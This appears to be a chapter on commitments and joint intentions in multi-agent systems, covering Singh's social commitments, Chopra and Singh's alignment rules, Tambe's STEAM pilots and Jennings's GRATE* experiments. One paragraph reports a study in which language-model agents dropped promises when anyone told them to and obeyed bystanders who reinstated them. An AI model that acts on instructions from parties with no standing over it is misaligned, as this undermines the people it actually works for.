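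Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, points out that a wish to leave may pass, since a dull conversation can become interesting. Mastroianni and his colleagues checked this in another study, in which 91% of people who had felt ready to leave said they kept feeling that way until the end. Schroeder also asks whether people who are close handle endings better. The online group, who had mostly talked to family and friends, did no better than the strangers and near-strangers in the laboratory. But the settings differ too much for a firm conclusion, because outside events may have ended many of the online conversations.

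The studies did not compare people who had agreed on how long to talk with people who hadn't, so they cannot show whether commitment or politeness kept people talking. Mastroianni's explanation is closer to habit. He compares a conversation to a motorway with widely spaced exits. Someone who wants to leave in the middle of a story has to wait for the next exit or take an earlier one than they would like.

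A conversation would stop at the earlier of the partners' two preferred times under a notice rule, which lets either partner end it by saying so, and at the later time under a permission rule, which requires both to agree. For the laboratory pairs, the difference would have been ten minutes on average, or about two-thirds of the conversation.

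## Commitments as public obligations between agents

Tim agreed to walk to the village and then turned back, so Sally can complain about him without knowing what he was thinking. The computer scientist Munindar Singh wanted commitments between software agents to work the same way. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), he objected to theories that explain messages by the agents' beliefs and intentions. When agents come from different designers, there is no uniform way to determine what they believe or intend, so no one can check whether they comply with such a theory.

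### Why nobody can check a weak goal

Suppose two haulage firms each send a lorry in a convoy, and each firm's own program, A or B, controls its lorry. A learns that the road ahead is closed but does not tell B, and B's lorry drives on for an hour. According to joint intention theory, A should have had the goal of making the closure mutually believed. B's owner cannot show that A lacked this goal. A's owner can answer that A had not yet concluded that the journey was hopeless, or that it was going to report later, since the theory sets no deadline. Reading A's code might not show whether A had the goal, because few programs keep a list of their beliefs, and two programs with identical lists may act on them differently.

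In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) object to the conversation policies of Smith and colleagues. They agree that a message needs a stated meaning, but think an account based on mental attributes cannot be verified. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) makes the same objection to KQML and FIPA's agent language.

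The objection has little force when one engineer builds the whole team. Tambe could inspect his own simulated pilots, and a designer can build agents to fit the definitions of Levesque and colleagues. Singh accepts in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that an engineer in this position may reasonably design every agent's goals and beliefs to fit its commitments, but he thinks methods for open systems cannot rely on such control.

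### Debtor, creditor and what is owed

In 1995, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that a theory of groups needs a notion between individual and collective commitment, which he called social commitment. This is a commitment that one agent has *to* another, who is then entitled to something, rather than a commitment that several agents share. Singh credits him with showing that such relationships do not reduce to mental attitudes.

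The usual notation has four places:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, what is owed)

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result) means that the debtor is committed to the creditor that the result will come about if the condition holds. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) gives the example of a seller, Bookie, who offers Alice a book for $12. The offer creates C(Bookie, Alice, Alice has paid $12, Alice has the book). Once Alice pays, the commitment is "detached", and Bookie owes her the book unconditionally. When she gets the book, the commitment is discharged. If she pays and the book never comes, Bookie has violated the commitment.

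Six operations change who owes what:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Create** | Debtor | The commitment comes into force |
| **Discharge** | Debtor | The commitment ends because the debtor has done what it owed |
| **Cancel** | Debtor | The commitment ends although the debtor has not done so |
| **Release** | Creditor | The commitment ends because the creditor lets the debtor off |
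| **Delegate** | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor |
| **Assign** | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor |

Authors define delegation differently. If Bookie delegates the delivery to Charlie, his commitment ends under Yolum and Singh's definition. Under Chopra and Singh's, he remains committed along with Charlie, so Alice can still hold Bookie responsible if Charlie fails to deliver.

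A commitment does not depend on what the debtor wants. In Singh's example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every ticketed passenger, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. A commitment does not depend on mutual belief either. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the kind of remote doubt that dissolves a joint commitment does not free Bianca from her offer.

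A social commitment is also easier to enter than a joint one. The establish-commitments protocol needs everyone's confirmation, whereas Singh requires only the debtor's word. Castelfranchi would require the creditor to accept, partly because an agent could otherwise "commit" itself to harming someone. Singh replies that a merchant's offer is already open while the customer is still considering it, and that refusing to accept a threat does not make anyone safer.

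Singh also lets the debtor cancel at will, whereas Gilbert holds that neither partner can rescind a joint commitment alone. But each commitment belongs to an organisational context, such as an online marketplace, which can penalise the debtor for cancelling. The marketplace might excuse a merchant who refunds the customer and cancels because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but punish one who cancels to charge somebody else more.

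Agents built on language models do not reliably distinguish between a creditor and anyone else when deciding whether a promise still holds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in a simulated workplace chat with scripted messages. Smaller models kept acting on promises from which the creditor had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. A public record of who owes what to whom would expose these errors but would not prevent them.

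### A purchase in two orders

A traditional protocol specifies which messages agents may send and in what order. Yolum and Singh instead define each message by its effect on commitments. The agents may then exchange any sequence of messages the definitions allow, and a run is complete when no unconditional commitment is outstanding.

Their example is NetBill, a protocol for buying goods such as software over the internet. The merchant sends the software in encrypted form, and the receipt that follows payment contains the key. A quote commits the merchant to send the software if the customer accepts, and the receipt if the customer pays. An acceptance commits the customer to pay if the software arrives. Sending the software also commits the merchant to send the receipt on payment, even if there was no quote. The same definitions therefore cover both an ordinary sale and one in which the merchant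 sends the software unasked:

| Message | Ordinary sale: what is now owed | Software first: what is now owed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant quotes a price** | Nothing unconditionally | (No quote) |
| **Customer accepts** | Merchant owes the software | (No acceptance) |
| **Merchant sends the software** | Customer owes payment | Nothing unconditionally |
| **Customer pays** | Merchant owes the receipt | Merchant owes the receipt |
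| **Merchant sends the receipt** | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second sale, the customer can ignore the software and owe nothing, as with a free trial. In the ordinary sale, a customer who stops at the same point leaves a debt unpaid because of their earlier acceptance, even though the merchant's last message was the same in both sales.

Agents can also use the definitions to plan. Yolum and Singh used a planning program to find ways to reach a state in which the merchant has sent the software and the customer owes payment. The program found the ordinary route and a shorter one in which the customer accepts without waiting for a quote.

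Some steps must still happen in order. In Yolum and Singh's version of NetBill, a payment counts only after the software has arrived, and a receipt counts only after payment. A complete run also does not prove that every agent fulfilled its commitments, because cancelling a commitment removes it just as discharging it does. To address this, Yolum and Singh require a debtor who cancels a commitment to take on another, usually as compensation.

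*G2CP* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that work on a shared graph of data. When A asks B to search part of the graph, B becomes committed to returning either the result or an error message. An audit log records the commitment, and A can repeat the search to check the answer. A could not check a report of B's intentions this way. The check is practical because the task is easy to repeat, which is rarely true of a delivery or a search on a mountain.

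Most current systems offer less. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compared 18 protocols for agent communication and found that they standardise connections and message formats better than shared meaning. Chesani, Mello and colleagues had already noted in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (2012) that social commitments were not yet widely adopted after more than a decade of research.

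### When the messages cross

Agents can have different views of a public commitment, because each works out what is owed from the messages it has sent and received, and messages take time to arrive. So agents again face the problem of establishing whether a commitment is over, even when they agree on what every message means.

Suppose Bookie offers Alice the book, hears nothing and repeats the offer. Meanwhile, Alice has sent a rejection, which crosses the repeated offer. Bookie sees the rejection last and thinks the offer is closed, while Alice sees the repeated offer last and thinks it is open. Or suppose Alice's payment crosses a cancellation from Bookie. She thinks he owes her the book, while he thinks she has paid for an offer that no longer existed.

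Chopra and Singh call two agents *aligned* if, whenever the creditor infers that a commitment holds, the debtor infers it too. In 2009, they proposed five principles to keep agents aligned:

- An offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. Bookie's repeated offer therefore does not reopen the deal. If he wants to make the same offer again, he must mark it as a new one.
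- A cancellation or release removes weaker commitments too, but has no effect while a strictly stronger one holds.
- An agent that sees a cancellation or release treats the commitment as having held before. A rejection that overtakes the original offer can then still defeat it.
- A creditor must tell the debtor when the condition has been met, and a debtor must tell the creditor when what is owed has come about.
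- The protocol settles in advance whether a payment or a cancellation wins when the two cross.

They prove that these rules guarantee alignment if every message arrives and messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent. The guarantee applies only when no message is in transit and agents have sent every notification they owe. A creditor can come to expect something new because the debtor has made an offer, or because the condition has been met and the creditor has reported this. A debtor can stop recognising a commitment because it cancelled, because the creditor released it, or because what was owed has come about. In all these cases, the other party has sent or received a message about the change.

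Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, found serious faults in this solution. A busy system may never have a moment with no messages in transit. The rules also let unrelated deals interfere with each other. If Alice has paid for two books, her two claims combine into one stronger claim to both, so a cancellation of one has no effect on her side. If the protocol gives cancellations priority, she must then release Bookie from both deliveries to restore agreement about one.

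Their revised version gives each deal a transaction number. A cancellation or release permanently ends everything in that transaction without affecting others. Messages can now arrive in any order. If they all eventually arrive and the agents send the required notifications, two agents who disagree about a commitment will come to agree, unless a stronger commitment replaces it.

Agreement can still leave someone worse off. If Alice's payment and Bookie's cancellation cross in transit, the revised rules end the transaction and both agree that he does not owe her the book, but she has still paid $12. Alignment only ensures that the parties agree on what is owed, so getting her money back depends on the marketplace or some other arrangement.

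### How alignment differs from mutual belief

Alignment requires far less than a joint persistent goal does. Whenever Alice thinks that Bookie owes her a book, he must think so too, but neither needs beliefs about what the other believes. A single notification is enough for alignment, even if there is no limit on how long it takes to arrive, whereas uncertainty about when a message will arrive can by itself prevent common knowledge.

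Chopra and Singh also reject the closing confirmation that Smith and Cohen require. In their view, an agent that had to wait for approval before cancelling or discharging a commitment would lose its autonomy. Acting without confirmation suits a seller who has delivered a book and wants to move on, but it would not suit the robots carrying a pane of glass, because one could let go before its notice arrived.

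However, the result depends on reliable delivery. If Bookie's cancellation never arrives, Alice goes on expecting the book. Bookie could repeat the message until she acknowledges it, but Chopra and Singh's theorems do not cover lost messages.

A greater difference is that alignment is one-sided. Chopra and Singh say that "no harm is done" if the debtor thinks a commitment still holds and the creditor doesn't. That is reasonable in a sale, where the aim is to protect the buyer's expectations. In a team, however, the debtor may keep working on a task that the creditor believes is over, which is the problem joint intention theory was designed to solve.

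Suppose A is coordinating a search, and B has committed to A that a lost walker will be found. The walker's sister phones A to say that he is safely home. In Chopra and Singh's logic, a commitment ends when what is owed comes about, whoever brings it about, so A infers that B owes nothing more. B, still on the mountain, infers that the commitment holds. A and B are aligned, because A expects nothing that B does not accept. Chopra and Singh's rules do not require A to tell B that the walker is safe. Creditors such as A must report that a condition has been met, but only debtors such as B must report that what is owed has come about. B could search all night without anyone breaking a rule. If A and B had a joint persistent goal of finding the walker, A would be committed to telling B.

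### Information that nobody is owed

A designer can close this gap by adding a commitment in the other direction, that A will tell B if A hears that the walker is safe. B then has a claim against A, and a record of the sister's call would show whether A had broken the commitment. But someone has to foresee the case and write the commitment down. News of a storm, a closed path or a second missing walker would each need its own rule, unless the designer writes a general duty to report anything relevant.

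A general duty to report brings back the original difficulty, because deciding whether A has broken it requires knowing what A had learned and whether A realised that it mattered to B. Chopra and Singh treat everything an agent observes as a message, including what it sees for itself. A's duty can then have a definite trigger, but B still cannot see what A has seen. Public commitments are therefore easier to check when the relevant events are public than when one agent has discovered something privately.

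Singh treats a team as an agent in its own right, to which each member has commitments. These can include supporting the other members and coordinating with them. Members need no mutual belief and may not know who else belongs, so people can join and leave one at a time. This suits a large volunteer search better than a definition that requires everyone's mental states to fit together. It also gives A a reason to tell B, because A owes the team support. But "support" is too vague to verify, and the more precisely a designer defines it, the more unforeseen cases the definition will miss.

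In some teams, the structure of the commitments can help with this. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that delegate parts of their tasks, so that each commitment may depend on others below it. When a commitment ends, those supporting it are closed or released on agreed terms. If A had promised the family to find the walker and delegated part of the search to B, the end of A's promise would also end B's search. These links resemble the chain of reason clauses in joint intention theory, but they come from delegation. Two friends who search on their own initiative, each having promised only the family, would have no such link to each other.

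A team can also fail even when its agents keep every commitment. *GenCoord* (2026), a protocol for language-model agents with tasks in a physical environment, checks separately whether the agents fulfilled their commitment and whether they achieved the original task. B may search the whole valley that A assigned and find nobody, because the walker is in the next one. B has then fulfilled the commitment, and only concern for the shared goal would lead B to mention the footprints heading over the ridge.

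Public commitments are the better basis for the two haulage firms, because each needs something it can hold the other to. They could agree that each program must forward any road-closure notice within five minutes, and check the message logs afterwards. Joint intention theory better explains why a good partner would also pass on a rumour of ice, even though the agreement doesn't require it. A firm can build that concern for the joint journey into its own program, but it cannot verify that the other firm has done the same.

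## Joint intentions in working agent teams

A designer who controls every agent in a team can build concern for the joint task into all of them. In the 1990s, Tambe did this with STEAM and Jennings with GRATE*, the successor to his GRATE system. Both adopted joint intentions after teams with hand-written coordination failed.

### How the helicopter company broke down

In Tambe's simulation, a company of up to eight attack helicopters leaves its base and stops at a holding point while one or two scouts fly ahead to check the battle position. The others then fly forward, hide behind the terrain and rise briefly to fire missiles. Each pilot is a separate program built in Soar, a general architecture for rule-based agents. The pilot's plans, called operators, contain rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop.

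The hand-written coordination plans, such as one for a scout to radio the others once it had checked the battle position, worked with two or three pilots. Larger missions in 1995 and 1996 went wrong in ways that nobody had planned for. Tambe lists nine breakdowns, including these five:

- The commander flew home alone, as mentioned earlier.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report.
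- The orders did not make anyone the scout, so the company reached the holding point and waited indefinitely.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over.
- Two companies shared a radio channel by accident. One commander's first message got lost, and that company never moved.

Tambe's *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments*, a 1996 paper on the forerunner of STEAM, explains the commander's behaviour. Each pilot coordinated with one assigned partner. The enemy had shot down the commander's partner, and the commander had no instructions for dealing with anyone else.

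Tambe first tried adding a new coordination plan for each failure. But he could write one only after seeing the failure, new failures kept appearing as the missions grew, and the plans were hard to reuse elsewhere. He traced the trouble to the pilots' programs, which had operators for each pilot's own activities but none for the company's. For example, "waiting while the scout checks the battle position" is an activity of the whole company, and no single helicopter does all of it. Without a representation of that shared task, no pilot could work out that the scout's crash had made it impossible.

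### Team operators and the team state

STEAM represents such shared tasks as team operators, and the pilots' joint intentions to carry them out form a hierarchy. The company jointly intends to carry out the mission and, as part of that, to engage the enemy. Within the engagement, each pilot individually intends to use its own weapons.

Each pilot also keeps a private state, which holds its own beliefs, and a *team state*, which holds what it takes the team to believe mutually, such as who the members are and where they are going. The pilots share no memory, so each has its own copy of the team state. To keep the copies consistent, a pilot may change its copy only while carrying out a team operator.

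The crucial rule is that a pilot can end a team operator only by updating the team state. Suppose the commander comes to believe that the engagement is over:

1. The commander's private belief matches one of the conditions for ending the team operator "engage". A designer has listed these conditions, which make the task achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.
2. The commander finds that this belief is missing from its copy of the team state.
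3. It therefore forms the goal of telling the team, and broadcasts the news unless the message would cost more than it is worth.
4. The commander and the pilots who receive the message update their team states, which ends the operator for all of them.

This lets a program carry out the duty to inform. The pilot also gives the message high priority, which supplies some of the urgency missing from the theory. But the pilot does not wait for acknowledgements before treating the news as mutually believed. If a message gets lost, the copies of the team state will differ, and some pilots may carry on with a task that others have ended.

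### The tank on the route

Suppose the company is following its flight plan home when the fourth pilot sees an enemy tank on the route. The tank makes the flight plan unachievable. The pilot may not simply swerve away, because following the plan is a joint intention, so it broadcasts a short message:

| Part of the message | What it tells the others |
|---|---|
| **ν4** | The fourth pilot is speaking |
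| **terminate-JPG fly-flight-plan** | The joint commitment to the flight plan is over |
| **evade tank** | The company must evade a tank |
| **elaborations 61000 41000 right** | The tank's coordinates and direction |

Joint intention theory requires the pilot to establish a mutual belief that the flight plan is unachievable, but not to say where the tank is. The others need its location for their next task, evading the tank. STEAM therefore lets a designer declare that one operator depends on information from another. When a pilot announces that an operator has ended, it includes whatever information the dependent operator needs. Scouts likewise report the enemy's position when they announce that they have finished scouting.

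Tambe notes that the pilots could instead derive such messages from the SharedPlans axioms about helping, but this would take more reasoning. Declaring the dependency is quicker, but the designer must foresee what the next task will need.

The separation between teamwork and flying also made some changes easier. The company flew over enemy vehicles until military experts asked that it avoid them. The programmers had to write the evasive manoeuvres, but to coordinate the pilots they only had to add a condition under which the flight plan became unachievable. The existing rules then made any pilot who saw a vehicle tell the rest.

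### Working out that a task has failed

A duty to report is no help when the only agent that knows about a failure has crashed. The others have to infer that the task is in trouble from what has happened to their teammate. For this, STEAM uses *roles*, which are the parts that members or subteams play in a team operator. A designer can relate them in three ways:

- **AND**: the team needs every role. Scouting the battle position requires both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them.
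- **OR**: the team needs at least one of the roles. An engagement can continue as long as one helicopter can still fight.
- **Dependency**: one member can perform its role only if another performs its own.

Designers can combine these relations. If a task needs C and either A or B, it can still succeed after losing A or B alone, but not after losing C. A formation of three helicopters has an OR relation, but both followers depend on the leader. If one follower crashes, the others can fly on, but if the leader crashes, neither follower can perform its role and the formation fails.

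Pilots can learn that a role has been lost by seeing that a helicopter has been destroyed or by hearing from the team member who held the role. They also treat a role as unfilled if nobody has been assigned to it. This is harder for simulated football players, who must infer from a teammate's movements what it is doing, such as running to receive a pass.

Role monitoring also affects when a joint commitment ends. If the enemy shoots down one of eight helicopters, that pilot no longer has the team's goal, so on Tambe's reading of the original theory, the joint commitment ends. In Tambe's 1996 version, the team stays committed unless the lost role was critical, because giving up the whole mission would waste the others' efforts.

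### Repair as a joint intention

When the pilots infer that a team operator has become unachievable, they start another team operator called "repair". If a critical role is vacant, they proceed as follows:

1. Each pilot looks for members or subteams with the right abilities, including itself.
2. It rules out any whose present role is also critical.
3. A suitable pilot, or the leader of a suitable subteam, announces that it is taking over.
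4. The replacement drops its old role.

Because repair is a joint intention, the pilots are committed to telling each other whether it has succeeded or failed. A replacement scout cannot leave for the battle position without telling the rest of the company, because filling the role completes the repair. If nobody can fill the role, the repair is unachievable, and the company starts a team operator for complete failure, which for the attack helicopters means flying home together.

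The 1996 paper gives the example of a company of five helicopters in which the first is both commander and scout. If it crashes, its two roles pass to different helicopters. The third takes over the scouting because it is the only other one that can scout, and the second becomes commander because it is next in the chain of command.

The five breakdowns needed different remedies:

| Breakdown | Mechanism in STEAM | What happens now |
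|---|---|---|
| **Commander leaves alone** | A team operator ends only through the team state | The commander tells the company that the engagement is over |
| **Scout crashes** | AND relation between scouts and waiting helicopters | The company finds no replacement and flies home |
| **Nobody is assigned to scout** | AND relation, followed by repair | Another subteam takes over the scouting |
| **Ammunition runs out** | OR relation between the helicopters | The company infers that it cannot continue the engagement |
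| **First message gets lost** | The leader repeats a request that gets no response | The company has another chance to receive the message |

Joint intention theory directly provides the remedy in the commander's case, and the commitment that comes before a joint intention explains why a leader repeats its request. The other three cases depend on role monitoring, which Tambe had to add. The theory specifies what a member should do after discovering that a task is impossible, but in these cases the difficulty was discovering that it was impossible.

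### How far the rules could be reused

STEAM pilots took part in about ten military exercises, in which expert human pilots set the missions and gave favourable evaluations. Tambe also reused the rules for Transport, in which escorts protect helicopters carrying troops from ships, and for RoboCup, a football tournament for robots and simulated players:

| Domain | Total rules per agent | STEAM rules used | Share of STEAM reused | Team operators |
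|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1,575 | 283 | First use | 17 |
| **Transport** | 1,333 | 283 | 100% | 14 |
| **RoboCup** | 454 | 110 | 38% | 11 |

Tambe wrote no new rules for coordination or communication in Transport. The RoboCup players used fewer of the existing rules, because general teamwork rules depend on agents seeing what is happening to the team, and the players were poor at judging positions and movements. They often could not tell that a teammate had failed to make a pass, for example, so they had little use for the rules on role monitoring and repair.

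The full reuse in Transport does not show how easily another designer could apply STEAM to a very different task, because both helicopter domains use the same simulator. A count of rules also does not measure how well a team performs, or how much work designers must still do to specify when each operator ends and how its roles fit together. Tambe estimates that hand-written coordination for the attack company would need at least 51 extra operators, three for each of its 17 team operators, but nobody built that version for comparison.

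Tambe reports that the new pilots avoided almost all of the old pilots' failures in benchmark runs. He does not give failure rates for the old and new pilots on the same missions, and he knew about the earlier failures when he designed STEAM. The results show that a team can run on rules inspired by joint intentions, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the theory.

### Three kinds of team in an electricity network

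Jennings had run a more controlled comparison several years earlier. His first system, GRATE, coordinated agents in electricity management and in diagnosing faults in the controller of a particle accelerator. Jennings recalls in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* that the agents became uncoordinated whenever something unexpected happened, such as new information that made a goal pointless. GRATE already had a rule that an agent should report back after finishing a task for another agent, but only because a designer had thought of it. In GRATE*, Jennings derived such rules from his theory of joint responsibility.

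Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, tested GRATE* on the monitoring, diagnosing and blackout-mapping programs from his electricity example. The scenario came from a real application in northern Spain, but the experiments ran in a simulator. Jennings compared three kinds of team:

- **Responsible** agents formed joint intentions, and an agent that dropped its commitment told the others why.
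- **Implicit** groups had no joint intentions. Each agent planned its own work and sent the others any results that it knew would interest them.
- **Selfish** agents formed joint intentions in the same way as responsible ones, but an agent that found a problem stopped work without telling anyone.

Responsible and selfish agents differ only in whether they report problems, so comparing them isolates the effect of the duty to inform.

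The main measure was wasted effort, the number of processing cycles between the event that ruined the joint activity and the moment an agent stopped working on it. For example, if a fault turns out at cycle 10 to be momentary, and the diagnosing program stops at cycle 15, the program has wasted five cycles. The whole joint activity took 68 cycles, and a message normally took one cycle to arrive.

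Four kinds of problem made the agents' current work pointless, and Jennings recorded whether the agents that had not detected the problem found out about it:

| Problem | Responsible | Implicit | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The fault was only momentary** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Too little data for a diagnosis** | Yes | No | No |
| **The network has changed too much** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **The monitoring program has lost its data feed** | Yes | No | No |

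The monitoring program checks the network every seven cycles. In a responsible team, it detects at the end of a check that the fault has gone, and the other programs stop one message later. In a selfish team, the diagnosing program keeps working until it finishes, which wastes 58 cycles if the fault disappears at cycle 10.

The implicit groups did as well as the responsible teams when the problem was a change in the network, because the monitoring program sent out such results anyway. They did badly when the problem was in an agent's own work. If the diagnosing program stopped for lack of data, it had no result to send. The monitoring program would then have continued forever, so Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles. Sharing useful results can therefore sometimes replace the duty to inform, but a failure often produces no result to share.

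In a fifth experiment, Jennings gave the agents extra tasks that delayed their joint work, and made the steps of that work depend more closely on each other. Responsible agents announced their delays, so their teammates could do something else in the meantime. Agents in the implicit group sat idle waiting for each other. The implicit group finished later and spent more effort on the joint task, although Jennings expected a smaller difference in the original scenario.

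Finally, Jennings varied the chance of a problem from 0 to 100%, averaging over 100 runs at each level. As problems became more likely, the responsible team wasted the least effort and the selfish team the most, with the implicit group in between. Jennings and Mamdani (1999) report the same ranking in *Using joint responsibility to co-ordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*. They conclude that even if self-interest leads agents to cooperate, it should not govern what they do once they have started. This conclusion fits the earlier example of the two drivers in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

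Responsible teams started work at cycle 19, while the first agent in the implicit group started at cycle 7. When messages took fifteen cycles to arrive, responsible teams did not start until cycle 131. Most of this delay came from agreeing afresh on who would do what and when, so it was due more to planning together than to reporting problems. Jennings and Mamdani suggest that agents could avoid much of it by reusing arrangements that had worked before. The responsible team needed noticeably more processing power than the implicit group only when agents could apply fewer than five coordination rules per cycle.

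These experiments are better evidence for the duty to inform than the STEAM reuse figures are, but their measure, wasted effort, favours it. The measure counts the work that agents continue after a problem arises but leaves out the effort of sending messages. The agents also recognised problems correctly, so the experiments did not test the risk that an agent would mistakenly announce that a task was impossible and make its whole team abandon useful work.

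### Later teams of agents, robots and people

Researchers later extended these systems. Kaminka and colleagues describe CAST, which draws on joint intention theory and has agents send teammates facts that they need before starting a task. STEAM's pilots also sent teammates the tank's coordinates, but only when they announced the end of a task. A later extension of STEAM let members work out whether it was worth reorganising the team after a failure.

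Kaminka and colleagues built two systems that, like STEAM, linked a shared plan to a hierarchy of teams. DIESEL controlled characters in a virtual game and needed only about 100 rules, of which 25 covered basic teamwork. BITE ran on physical robots, including Sony's robot dogs, which moved in formation. It replaced STEAM's single procedure for agreeing on the next task with a library of procedures. A designer can, for example, have the robots bid for places in a formation and use another method to divide up a different task.

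Human partners posed a different problem, because a designer cannot install rules for teamwork in a person. COLLAGEN, a toolkit that Charles Rich and Candace Sidner built in the 1990s, helped a software agent work with a user on tasks such as arranging air travel. It drew on SharedPlans instead of joint intentions. As Tambe describes it, COLLAGEN managed the conversation between the user and an existing agent and kept a structured history of what the two had done. Tambe built teamwork into the agents themselves, which he thought better suited to close collaboration with many nested goals.

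*Two Decades of Multiagent Teamwork Research*, written around 2010 by Taylor, Jain, Tambe and colleagues, calls reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions the dominant approach to agent teamwork in the mid-1990s. Programmers could implement its logic directly, use it to explain existing systems or take it as inspiration for programs in other languages, and the paper credits this last use with making large teams possible. STEAM is an example, since its pilots follow ordinary rules and do not prove theorems about their joint intentions.

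Later methods moved much of the reasoning to a planning stage before the agents start work. Some calculate what each agent should do when observations are uncertain and actions are unreliable, and can produce plans that are provably close to the best possible. But Taylor and colleagues point out that these methods often fail to scale to large teams. They argue for combining them with more reasoning during the task, as in the earlier systems, so that agents can cope with events the plan did not cover.

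## When telling teammates is worth the cost

Jennings measured how much work his agents wasted, but not the burden of sending messages. Messages take up time and radio capacity, and in hostile territory they can put a team at risk. Tambe therefore gave the pilots in STEAM a rule for deciding when news is worth sending.

### The rule for ending a task

Suppose a pilot learns that a team task has ended. Finishing the task is worth B to the team, and a message costs c. The other pilots may already know, perhaps because they can see the same thing, but there is a probability τ that they don't. If they don't know and hear nothing, termination is miscoordinated, which costs the team M. The pilot has two options:

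- If it sends a message, everyone knows, and the team gets B − c.
- If it stays silent, the team gets B when the others already knew and B − M when they didn't. On average this is B − τM.

Sending is better when B − c is greater than B − τM. B cancels out, which leaves:

τM > c

So regardless of a task's value, a pilot should announce that the task is over only if the chance that its teammates don't know, times the cost of miscoordination, exceeds the cost of the message.

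The numbers in this example are invented. Sending a message reduces the team's utility by 4, and there is a 20% chance that the others have missed something the pilot has seen. If the company has passed a waypoint on its route, a misunderstanding would reduce utility by 10. The expected loss from silence is 2, so the pilot says nothing. If the pilot has seen an enemy tank on the route, a misunderstanding would reduce utility by 300. The expected loss is now 60, so the pilot broadcasts. In fog, the chance that the others have missed the waypoint might rise to 60%. The expected loss from silence would then be 6, so the pilot would announce the waypoint too.

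All these costs are costs to the team. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a driver lost 1 by reporting and made the other driver lose 5 by keeping quiet, so a selfish driver kept quiet. A driver who followed Tambe's rule would count the other driver's loss of 5 as a loss to the team, and would report.

### The rule for starting a task

By a similar rule, the pilots go through the establish-commitments protocol only if γE > c, where γ is the probability that the team is not yet jointly committed to the next task and E is the penalty for starting without that commitment.

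A pilot estimates γ from what the team has just been doing. If several tasks look equally good and the pilot picked one at random, its teammates may have picked another, so γ is high. If there is only one sensible next task and the same pilots have just finished a task together, γ is low, because they mutually believe the last task is over and are probably all moving on to the same one. If the next task brings in pilots who were not part of the last task, γ is high.

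Pilots sometimes reach different estimates of whether everybody is committed. A pilot that wrongly thinks everybody is will start work, then receive messages meant to establish the commitment, so it stops and goes through the protocol with the others. A pilot that wrongly waits for such messages will notice from other, unexpected messages that its teammates have gone ahead, and has to catch up.

STEAM uses only the values low, medium and high. A designer supplies the costs, and the pilots estimate the probabilities. They estimate τ by assuming that pilots in the same place can see the same things.

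### When the ending is uncertain

A pilot may not know whether a task has ended. A tank near the route might be a threat, or it might be too far away to matter. Let δ be the probability that it really does make the flight plan unachievable. If the pilot announces the end of the flight plan and is wrong, the team changes course for nothing, at a nuisance cost n. The pilot should announce the end only if:

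δτM > c + (1 − δ)n

When δ is 1, this rule is the same as the original. When δ is small and the nuisance cost of a false alarm is high, the rule keeps the pilot silent, which could be dangerous. Tambe therefore added a weaker message, warning only of a threat to the task. It has no nuisance cost but benefits the team less than a correct announcement would.

We can extend the invented example. A message still costs 4, the chance that the others have missed the tank is still 20%, and miscoordination would cost 300. A false alarm costs 50, and a warning is worth 6 less than a firm announcement. The expected losses are then:

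| Chance that the tank ends the flight plan | Stay silent | Announce the end | Warn of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 49 | 10 |
| 30% | 18 | 39 | 10 |
| 100% | 60 | 4 | 10 |

The pilot does best to keep quiet when the chance is below about 17%, to warn the others when it is between 17% and 88%, and to announce the end of the flight plan when it is higher. Joint intention theory has no equivalent of the warning, because members have a duty to inform the others only when they believe the task is over, not when they merely suspect it.

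A STEAM pilot that can no longer fight also reports this as a threat to the engagement. One such loss is less likely to end the engagement in a larger company, so δ falls as the number of helicopters rises.

### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rule in 1997 by comparing three kinds of helicopter company. *Balanced* pilots followed it. *Cautious* pilots ignored it and always sent a message. *Reckless* pilots sent one only if miscoordination, or starting without agreement, would be very costly. Companies of four flew the attack mission under six conditions:

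1. Normal conditions.
2. As in 1, but the whole company could hear messages that had previously reached only the commander.
3. As in 2, but the cost of a message rose from low to medium.
4. As in 3, but attacking simultaneously was only a medium priority.
5. As in 1, but with poor visibility.
6. As in 5, but the company could choose to halt at certain points on the way.

The balanced team completed its mission under all six conditions. It sent fewer messages in 2 to 4, where the pilots already shared more information or had less reason to talk. It sent more in poor visibility, because the pilots began to announce waypoints. When the pilots could halt, they also had to agree on whether to do so.

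The cautious team also completed its missions, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six attack helicopters, the simulation could no longer run this team in real time. Tambe ran every team on a single workstation, so the limit was due to the computers of 1997 as well as the number of messages. Cautious pilots sent most of their messages in the phases where they worked together most closely, but balanced pilots did not, because they had little to say while the work was going smoothly.

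In normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others almost certainly needed, though going without it would do only moderate harm. A rule that considered only how harmful miscoordination would be, and not how likely it was, missed this kind of message. Tambe designed condition 2 to get the reckless team past that point. The team then reached the battle position but got stuck there because other messages weren't sent.

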